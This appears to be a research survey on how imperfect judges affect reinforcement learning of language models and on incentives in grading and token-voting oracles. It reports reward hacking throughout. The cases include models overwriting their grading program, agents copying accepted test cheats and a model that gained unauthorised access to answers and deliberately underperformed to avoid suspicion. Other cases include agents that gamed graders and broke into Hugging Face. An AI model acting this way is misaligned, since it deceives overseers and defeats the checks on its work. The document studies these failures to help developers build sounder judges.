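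The MATH-500 result is also weaker evidence for tolerance of wrong rulings than it looks. Lv and colleagues reached a peak score of 70.21% by rewarding stock reasoning phrases without checking any answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families improved little or got worse. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, that Qwen model can complete the text of more than half of them, so it had probably seen many of them before. Training may therefore have brought out abilities the model already had, with the rulings contributing little.

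### A wrong answer that always passes

The derivation of *J*/σ assumes that the judge approves all wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose instead that the judge always approves one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the agent's wrong answers, and approves 11% of the others. The average ρ+ is still 0.2 and *J* is still 0.7, but the agent now makes three kinds of attempt: correct answers, wrong answers that are always approved, and wrong answers that are approved 11% of the time.

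| Kind of attempt | Share at the start | Chance of approval | Average weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| Wrong, always approved | 5% | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Other wrong | 45% | 0.11 | −0.88 |

At first, training mostly replaces the other wrong answers with correct ones, and accuracy rises much as the average *J* predicts. Once those are gone, the only wrong answers left are the kind that always passes, for which *J* is 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1. Correct answers now get below-average rewards, so training gradually replaces them. This can start slowly because the agent rarely gives the always-approved answer at first. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.55 to about 0.9 and eventually to 1, while accuracy rises and then falls to zero.

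If the judge never rejected correct answers, *J* would be zero against the kind of wrong answer it always approves. Training would favour neither correct answers nor that kind of wrong answer, so accuracy would stop improving at whatever mixture of the two the agent had reached.

### Exploitable errors planted in a perfect judge

Egashira and colleagues added known kinds of errors to an otherwise perfect judge. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each on adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, then measured how often a single attempt was correct.

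| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

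Before training, the models were correct about 21% and 16% of the time. Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by a few points and OLMo's by more, though both models still improved greatly. The polite word and the tolerance for near misses stopped improvement early. The name of the programming language left both models far worse than before training.

This judge never rejected a correct answer because of the planted word, so *J* against the always-approved attempts was zero, and by the example above, learning should have stood still. The collapse happened because training reinforces ways of working, and a way of working is right only some of the time. At the start, ordinary working earned a reward about one time in five, while an attempt with the planted word earned one every time. With the polite word, the models kept doing ordinary arithmetic, because the word fits in front of it. The other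 word led them to write imitation computer programs and invent the output, and they lost the working that had produced correct answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage". They compute the weight that a perfect judge would have given each attempt and average it over the attempts that contain the planted phrase. A negative value means attempts with the phrase are worse than the model's average. They then did 51 more training runs, each with a different three-word phrase. Phrases with a negative value caused collapse if the model already used them often. Two phrases had nearly the same value, −0.13 and −0.14, but the untrained model used the first in 12.8% of attempts and the second in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with the first phrase and 89% with the second, which the model learned to stop using before it could learn to exploit it.

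An exploit also has to work reliably. When the judge approved the programming-language word only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect judge. Doing the task normally probably earned more reward once it succeeded more than half the time.

The judge's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the judge accepted, allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The judge then made fewer mistakes at the start, but OLMo in particular ended up worse than with the full range, possibly because it learned from the one-sided rule to overestimate or underestimate.

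False negatives, even extreme ones, did less harm. A judge that rejected every answer written in English gave almost no rewards at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But a model cannot get around a judge that rejects every answer on a subject, because no change to its answers earns a reward.

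### Errors in working judges

The judges that developers use in practice also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run with an AI judge, 94% of the agent's outputs became the same short stock phrase, which the judge approved. With another AI judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into worthless outputs that took over within about 170 steps.

Some agents can overwrite the program that judges them. Gupta and Joshi describe a small Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, that tried this early in training, failed, and went back to honest work. Later it succeeded, and it ended up overwriting the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of its programming tasks. Models learn to tamper most readily when honest work seldom earns a reward. In another experiment that gave eight models the opportunity, only two learned to do it.

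A positive average *J* does not guarantee that training with an AI judge will improve the agent. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the agent worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a *J* of 0.62. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with AI models that predicted whether each test would pass. Their agent reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, based on one run each.

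Test suites with gaps can be less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. After 400 steps, the copy trained with the original tests had received 8.37 points more reward. On new tasks scored with the stricter tests, it was 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

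Some of the extra reward went to faulty programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 approved programs that the stricter tests rejected and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. Faulty or overly strict extra tests had wrongly rejected most of the rest. But the agent did not learn to produce more faulty programs. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

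The approval rates explain much of this. When tests pass both correct programs and a certain kind of faulty program, both earn the same reward, so *J* between them is close to zero. There was also no easily learned habit that guaranteed approval, since a program still had to pass some tests. Any harm would also have been hard to see, because both copies improved by less than three points on new tasks of the same kind. A larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

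Zhang could predict which tasks would more often reward wrong programs. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang checked how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks where at least one did, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A small check before training can therefore show which tests need repair first.

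### Why the error rate changes during training

ρ+ is an average over the wrong attempts that the agent currently makes. It can change even if the judge stays exactly the same. In the three-way example, suppose that training removes nine-tenths of the other wrong answers and leaves the always-approved kind at 5% of attempts. ρ+ then rises from 0.20 to 0.58. The agent has not learned to exploit anything yet. It has stopped making the mistakes that the judge catches, and the remaining ones are those that the judge misses.

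ρ+ rises further as models learn to exploit the judge. For Egashira and colleagues' judge that accepted near misses, ρ+ reached almost 1 by about step 50. ρ− can fall instead. For the judge that rejected English, it started near 1 and fell quickly as the models changed how they wrote.

More capable models also make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well AI judges assess other models' solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the share of wrong solutions that a judge without an answer key rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. ρ+ therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, and at 0.83 any ρ− above 0.17 makes *J* negative. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, and 0.6% of those to the easiest. These figures compare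 different models, and nobody has yet tracked this effect in a single agent during training.

A judge's *J* may therefore be very different halfway through training from what the developer measured beforehand. The developer has to audit a sample of the agent's current attempts, and repeat the audit as the agent changes. Having a trusted judge rule on part of the training can also prevent some collapses, at a cost. Adding more AI judges may help less than one would expect from their number, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

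### Correcting for known error rates

When errors are random and their rates known, a developer can correct the reward much as with the forecaster's score. The corrected reward is

(*r* − ρ+) / *J*,

where *r* is 1 for approved work and 0 for rejected work. With a ρ+ of 0.2 and a ρ− of 0.1, approval is worth 1.14 and rejection −0.29. A correct attempt then earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect judge.

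GRPO would cancel this correction if the developer applied it directly to the rewards. Subtracting the group's average removes the ρ+, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the *J*. The correction therefore has to come after these steps. *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows that the correction then recovers the correct update exactly, on average, if the algorithm omits the division by the standard deviation. With the division, the recovery is approximate. Egashira and colleagues describe one such correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. It restores the size of the update, but a low *J* also magnifies the update's randomness.

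*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* derives this kind of correction and another that needs only ρ−. Gupta and Joshi explain that a developer can estimate ρ− during training by sending about 10% of the rejected attempts to a small second judge. For a judge that wrongly rejected certain answer formats, this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real judges, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points, and the method from *Noise-corrected GRPO* added up to 6.7.

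These methods fail when the errors follow the model's own mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. Such a key rewards the mistake the model is inclined to make and rejects the correct answer. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers became less varied. On MATH-500, it scored 9 points lower than after training on correct keys, and about the same as a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

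With half of the answer keys wrong, none of five improved algorithms did better than standard GRPO, and all five scored at least three points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct keys. One of the five corrected for wrong keys using the true error rates. On a question whose key is the model's own mistake, *J* against that mistake is −1, because the judge always approves the mistake and always rejects the correct answer. A correction based on average error rates multiplies the update by a positive number, so it cannot reverse the update's direction. To do that, the developer would have to know which keys are wrong, and could then fix them instead.

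Correcting wrong reference answers does help. The same researchers examined 600 tasks from a widely used collection in which a model translates questions into database queries. They found and corrected errors in 62% of the reference answers. Training on the original answers instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5–12% across five models. Earlier reports that models can learn from entirely wrong reference answers had a related flaw, since at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right.

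### Which agents the evidence covers

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Most of the tasks were mathematical, the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run. Stronger models may use exploits less, because they solve more tasks honestly and have less to gain from exploits, or more, because they can find exploits that weaker models would never produce.

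The survey found no training studies of agentic verification, where the judge rules on long tasks that an agent carries out with tools, so the evidence comes from audits. In one audit, a program that searched for weaknesses found a code change that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In another, 13 leading models exploited the automatic graders of tool-use tasks in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Making those graders harder to manipulate cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

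## How does an agent act once it has a view of its judge?

When an agent chooses the actions it expects its judge to accept, a false belief about the judge can lead the agent to game it, even when the judge would have rewarded honest work more often.

### Honest work or gaming

Suppose an agent can approach a task in two ways. It can work honestly, and its work is then correct 60% of the time. Or it can game the judge, which means aiming for acceptance instead of correctness, and the judge accepts that kind of work 50% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of correct honest work and 10% of incorrect honest work, so an honest attempt has a 58% chance of acceptance:

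0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

An agent that cares only about acceptance will work honestly, because 58% is more than 50%. But suppose it believes that the judge accepts only 60% of correct work. It then expects honest work to succeed 40% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Gaming now looks better, although it is no easier and the judge has not changed. The break-even acceptance rate for correct work, *a*, satisfies 0.6*a* + 0.04 = 0.50, so it is about 77%. An agent that expects a lower rate will game.

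The general formula is again ρ+ + *J*·*c*, where *c* is the share of honest work that is correct, but it now uses the error rates that the agent believes the judge has. The agent's choice also depends on how hard the task is.

| Honest work is correct | Expected acceptance, accurate belief | Expected acceptance, pessimistic belief |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 55% |
| 60% | 58% | 40% |
| 30% | 34% | 25% |
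| 0% | 10% | 10% |

With accurate beliefs, the agent games the judge when its honest work is correct less than half the time. The pessimistic belief raises that threshold to 80%. On a task the agent cannot do, gaming has better odds than honest work, whatever the agent believes about how the judge treats correct work.

The false belief also lowers the agent's reward, since gaming succeeds 50% of the time and honest work would have succeeded 58% of the time. Training can correct this as long as the agent still makes some honest attempts, because those earn more on average. Once the agent games every time, it no longer receives rulings on honest work, which would show that the belief is false.

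### Audits and penalties

Let *d* be the chance that an audit catches gaming, and *L* the agent's loss if caught, measured in acceptances. Gaming is then worth 0.50 − *dL*. To keep the pessimistic agent honest on the 60% task, *dL* has to be at least 0.10. A 10% chance of losing one acceptance is enough, and so is a 1% chance of losing ten. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models agents that fake the features a classifier uses, also finds that detection and penalty affect the agent's choice only through their product. This assumes the chance of detection depends on which features the agent fakes, not on how much it fakes them. If bigger fakes are easier to catch, the agent may do better by spreading its faking over several features.

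Audits also make mistakes. If an audit wrongly flags honest work with probability *f*, the penalty's deterrent effect is only (*d* − *f*)*L*. With *d* at 20% and *f* at 5%, deterring the pessimistic agent takes a penalty of at least 0.67 instead of 0.50, and if *f* equals *d*, no penalty is large enough.

A developer could also make honest work more attractive by allowing appeals. The pessimistic agent estimates that the judge wrongly rejects 40% of correct work. If it also estimated that an appeal would reverse at least 42% of those rejections, the expected reward for honest work would be at least as high as for gaming, even without a penalty.

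Penalties deter an agent only if it treats them as something to avoid. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor was asked in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Because the result comes almost entirely from Anchor, it is weak evidence of how other agents would respond.

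A penalty during training works differently, because it changes the model even if the prospect of a penalty does not affect its behaviour. But training penalises only the gaming that an audit catches, so it can favour gaming that is harder to catch. A model that expects an audit may also disguise its work without any further training. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

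Models do not always work out such incentives for themselves. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose from a menu of reports about which factors had influenced an answer. Hiding influences had the highest payoff when the audit rule depended on the report, while the truthful report did when the rule was independent of it. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always switched between hiding and truth as the rule changed. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. In a simulation with agents that always chose the report with the highest payoff, a minimum audit rate of 10%, applied regardless of the report, was enough to make 98.4% of reports truthful.

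### Yes-men

So far we have described the judge only by its two error rates. If the judge also forms an opinion, the agent can aim to match it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) analyses firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective evaluation. Firms pay this way to make workers work hard, but it also gives workers an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* gives a plain version of the model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter, and a worker can produce a better one through effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only pay the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. A worker who has no idea what the boss thinks does best to research the question carefully and report the result. But a worker who can find out what the boss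 thinks will also earn more by finding out, although this tells the boss nothing new.

Suppose the worker's research points to 100, while a remark by the boss suggests that the boss's own estimate is 80. The research has an error variance of 1 and the boss's estimate has one of 4. The remark conveys that estimate imprecisely, which adds 5 to the variance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most accurate combination gives the remark a weight of 1/10, for an estimate of 98. A worker paid for closeness to the boss's estimate gives the remark a weight of (1 + 4)/10, or 1/2, and reports 90. Even a boss who knows the weights cannot fully undo this without knowing exactly what number the worker took from the remark. The boss's best reconstruction of the worker's research has an error variance of 6 instead of 1.

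Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay entirely to keep its workers honest. In the simple model, a boss who keeps incentive pay should hide his opinion until the last possible moment. If he pays several workers for agreeing with one another, he should also keep them from conferring. Overcoming Bias observes that real bosses of yes-men usually make their views known instead. One explanation it offers is that their own superiors judge them in the same way, so a boss whose subordinates disagree with him looks incompetent.

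### Judges who gain by misreporting

A judge may also profit from a false ruling. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003) studies contracts in which pay depends on subjective evaluations. If a boss owes a $100 bonus for good work, and only the boss can judge its quality, the boss saves $100 by calling good work bad. Lang (2023) quotes Macleod's conclusion that no contract can draw out honest subjective evaluations if one side receives everything the other pays.

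The usual remedy is a payment to someone outside the contract. Suppose the boss must pay $100 either way, to the worker after a good evaluation or to a charity after a bad one. The boss then saves nothing by lying. But the boss and worker together lose $100 after every bad evaluation, even a fair one.

*A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay* (Macleod, 1999) derives a contract that loses less. The boss pays a bonus when satisfied with the work, and pays a penalty only when the worker disagrees with a negative evaluation. The contract therefore becomes more efficient the more closely their judgments match. If the penalty goes to an outsider, the worker gains nothing by disputing a fair evaluation.

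Macleod's 2003 paper finds that the best contract relies on bonuses instead of the threat of dismissal, and has smaller pay differences than a contract based on measures that outsiders can verify.

### What carries over to a trained model

The yes-man problem applies to AI judges almost unchanged. A judge that compares an answer with its own opinion rewards agreement, and training makes agreement more common whether or not the agent has any beliefs about the judge. Hiding the judge's opinion is hard, because thousands of rulings reveal it. The agent may also have learned from much the same text as the judge and so share many of its opinions from the start. Prendergast's remedy of giving up incentive pay would mean keeping the judge's opinion out of the reward and using it only to evaluate the finished model.

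Macleod's problem arises when the judge can gain by rejecting correct work. That doesn't apply to a test suite, but it might apply to a customer whose rating serves as the reward, if a bad rating brings a refund, or to a token holder who votes on a question after betting on it. Scaling down the rewards in GRPO would not reproduce the smaller pay differences in Macleod's contract, because halving every reward also halves the standard deviation by which the algorithm divides.

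Marchegiani et al. (2016) distinguish two errors in workplace appraisals: failing to reward a worker who made an effort, and rewarding one who did not. They note that supervisors in many organisations are systematically too lenient. In experiments with people, failing to reward deserving workers reduced effort more than rewarding undeserving ones did. In the choice model above, wrong rejections are also the more dangerous error for honesty, but for a different reason. They lower the expected return on honest work without changing the return on gaming.

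### One sentence about how acceptance works

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how information about rulings affects AI agents that work in teams. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent per round. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main analysis of each experiment in advance. Fourteen experiments used a single model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

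Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules. Software flagged likely cheats, and AI readers confirmed them without knowing which condition each agent was in.

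Honest work had no chance of acceptance here, so an agent that sought only acceptance would always have cheated, but just 7% of agents working alone did. The agents evidently gave the rule some weight, which has the same effect in the choice model as a penalty that applies without an audit.

In teams of 4 or 16, the agents shared a record of each member's earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round the record was empty, yet 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. These two groups also differ in team membership, but being in a team does not seem to matter much by itself.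 In another experiment with empty records, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

The agents could have guessed most of the information in the sentence, but stating it made the incentive explicit, much as the list of payoffs did in the experiment on audit rules. The result also limits a lesson one might draw from the choice model, that telling an agent the truth about its judge makes it more honest. This works when the judge accepts most correct work and the agent expects it to accept less, but an agent that learns its judge is certain to reject correct work has a reason to game the judge.

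### What agents learn from rulings on others

When a judge accepts a cheat, other agents can read about that false positive. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the teams' records, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment with three OpenAI models varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
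| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

To measure the label's effect, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how it was labeled in the record. The odds of copying were about 22 times as high when the cheat was labeled "accepted" as when it was labeled as rejected, marked as accepted but later reversed, or left unlabeled. Most agents still copied a cheat labeled "rejected". Single changes to a record with an accepted cheat had the following effects on gpt-5.6-luna.

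| Change to the record or instructions | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Removed the sentence on how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Removed the labels | 96% | 88% |
| Added a note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Added an honest agent's explanation of why it had stopped | 96% | 93% |

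The line about the audit also included the cheating agent's penalty, yet about two-thirds of the agents still followed its example. One reason may be that an honest program was still certain to fail, so even a small chance of getting away with cheating was better than none.

A more accurate judge reduced the copying but did not end it. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats (under 1%). Another agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's label, and in 59 of the 172 cases (34%), that agent cheated too. With so few false positives, they had little to do with this copying, which came from showing rejected work to other agents.

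Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later tasks, though not in every setting. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

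### Warnings from honest agents

Vaid also let agents post messages in a team chat. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 54 of 84 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. A message from the cheating agent in favour of its approach made no difference (53 of 84). In a separate experiment with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

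Warnings did much less once the cheat had been accepted. After the same message, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Vaid therefore suggests accepting a submission only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Honest agents could also be given a way to reverse an acceptance.

In the largest experiment, cheating spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours over five rounds. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at that point. Across the networks,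 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Permission or method?

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. Such reasoning can omit the real cause of an action, so Vaid puts more weight on the labels, which changed the agents' behavior even though the code was the same. The sentence about acceptance also led single agents to cheat when they had no example to copy.

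The rival explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. Every correct program failed, but an agent could see code that passed in a teammate's cheat. This would explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats and why cheating spread through the unlabelled networks. In an early experiment, showing single agents a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting it as an accepted teammate's work made no further difference. The source mattered more in another test, where agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by real agents and 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

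A third possibility, closer to the choice model, is that the agent learns from the label what the judge will accept. The note that the test was faulty helps to separate this from permission, because it made the earlier acceptance look like a mistake without hiding any code or saying that the judge would rule differently next time. The note cut cheating from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, which fits permission better than the other two explanations. With gpt-5.6-luna, cheating fell only to 81%, so seeing a method may have been enough for that model. A header stating that the record was only for information had little effect on gpt-4.1, whose cheating rate fell from 86% to 80%.

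All five OpenAI models and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, responded to accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not. It followed the rule in every case, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. It had evidently noticed the problem, so it probably could have written the cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the difference between models, but tested only one Anthropic model. In another study that Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

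All of these agents had fixed weights, so the experiments show how models react to rulings they read about, not what they learn from being rewarded. The tasks also gave honest agents no way to succeed. A version in which honest work passes 58% of the time and a known cheat passes 50% of the time would test the choice model more directly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Vaid changed what agents read while they worked, whereas Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs beforehand. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise that it was being tested and adjust its behaviour.

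The promise-breaking experiment with o3 was part of a larger study, most of which used matters of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. The researchers compared how often the copy trained on each set used each style.

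The documents describe a second party's preference because, in early trials with only one party's preference, models inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model that switches to single quotation marks after learning that the grader likes them may be trying to please users, who it assumes agree. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on most tests, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users had worked least well of the three.

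They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of its training, none of which had safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, two directions and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's supposed preferences influenced the model more as training went on, while results for pairings without the grader changed little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on the promise-breaking task, but uncertain on two other sets of tasks. Another honesty test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern as the promise-breaking task. Researchers at OpenAI had already found that o3's written reasoning about how it was graded or overseen increased during this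 kind of training.

Rewarding exploits had a stronger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to change test files while training on programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues compared how often each model built lists in a certain way when the grader supposedly preferred that way and when it supposedly preferred the alternative. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files. An exploitable error in training may therefore teach a model the exploit and also make it generally more responsive to its grader's apparent preferences.

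Reading a model's reasoning would catch only some of the actions it aims at its grader. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took such actions in 39–42%.

The method depends on whether the documents really change a model's beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used similar documents to present cheating on tests as acceptable. The models then described cheating favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after training taught them to cheat, which the documents were meant to prevent. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can predictably add new associations, but do not easily replace existing ones and can have unintended effects. A belief that the grader values honesty over finished work may have to replace an existing association, unlike a preference for one kind of quotation mark,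 which is new.

If a model doesn't adopt the belief that Højmark and colleagues try to train into it, their test will usually make it look less reward-seeking than it is. They acknowledge that a negative result could mean either that the model is indifferent to reward or that the training documents were poor. Side effects of the extra training are a bigger problem for their positive results, although comparing successive versions of the model reduces this problem somewhat, because each version received the same extra training. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

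### A mistaken belief in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had obtained answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them, and spent days preparing for that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame" that brought "no improvement on evaluation score". The agents thought their judge was stricter than it was, and since honest work offered them almost no chance of success, this belief led them to cheat more elaborately.

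## How do token-voting oracles decide disputed outcomes, and how well have they done it?

Token holders who judge a dispute earn more by voting with the majority, so each has to predict how the others will vote. UMA, the oracle that settles Polymarket's disputes, pays its voters this way. These voters are in a similar position to the agents in the previous section, which acted on what they believed their judge would accept.

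### Paying voters to agree

People who cannot communicate often choose the same thing because each picks what they expect the others to pick. The economist Thomas Schelling studied these choices, now called focal points or Schelling points. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for an arbitration system on the Solana blockchain, describes how Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used the idea to design an oracle called SchellingCoin. Token holders vote on a factual question by secret ballot. A voter with *h* tokens gains δ*h* for voting with the majority and loses δ*h* for voting against it, where δ is a fixed fraction.

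Suppose the true answer is "no", and 101 voters have each staked $100, with a δ of 10%.

| Your vote | Majority votes "no" | Majority votes "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (true) | +$10 | −$10 |
| "Yes" (false) | −$10 | +$10 |

Honest voting is an equilibrium, because voters who expect the others to be honest earn the most by being honest too. But the payoffs depend only on how the majority votes, so everyone voting "yes" is also an equilibrium. Everyone tossing a coin is a third equilibrium, but an unstable one, because any lean toward one answer gives everyone a reason to vote for it.

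The case for the system is that truth is the natural focal point, because voters who cannot confer can each look up the same fact but have no comparable way to agree on a falsehood. *Accord* makes this argument only for objective questions. The argument is weaker when the evidence is hard to find, the question has two readings, or voters can see some other signal of how the vote will go. A voter may be 90% sure the true answer is "no" and still think there is a 60% chance a large token holder will carry the vote for "yes". That voter would expect, on average, to gain $2 by voting "yes" and lose $2 by voting "no".

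Checking the evidence also takes more work than voting for the answer that seems likely to win. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* points out that UMA penalises voters who miss a vote, but does not pay them more for questions that are harder to check. On a difficult question, a voter may therefore do better to follow others than to investigate.

### A bribe that can cost nothing

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe that can move voters toward a false equilibrium at no cost to the briber, an idea he credits to Andrew Miller. In the example, someone who wants a "yes" ruling promises to pay $21 to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "yes" loses.

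| Your vote | Majority votes "no" | Majority votes "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (true) | +$10 | −$10 |
| "Yes" (false) | −$10 + $21 = +$11 | +$10 |

Voting "yes" now pays more in both columns. Voters who expect the attack to fail vote "yes" to collect the bribe, and voters who expect it to succeed vote "yes" to be in the majority. If all voters reason this way, "yes" wins and the briber owes nothing. In Buterin's version, majority voters receive a reward *P* and the others nothing, so the bribe is *P* plus a small amount ε. *P* corresponds to the $20 difference in the example above between being in the majority and the minority.

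The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable. In the worst case, the briber loses narrowly, with 50 votes for "yes" and 51 for "no", and owes $1,050. A blockchain contract could hold that sum and pay it out automatically.

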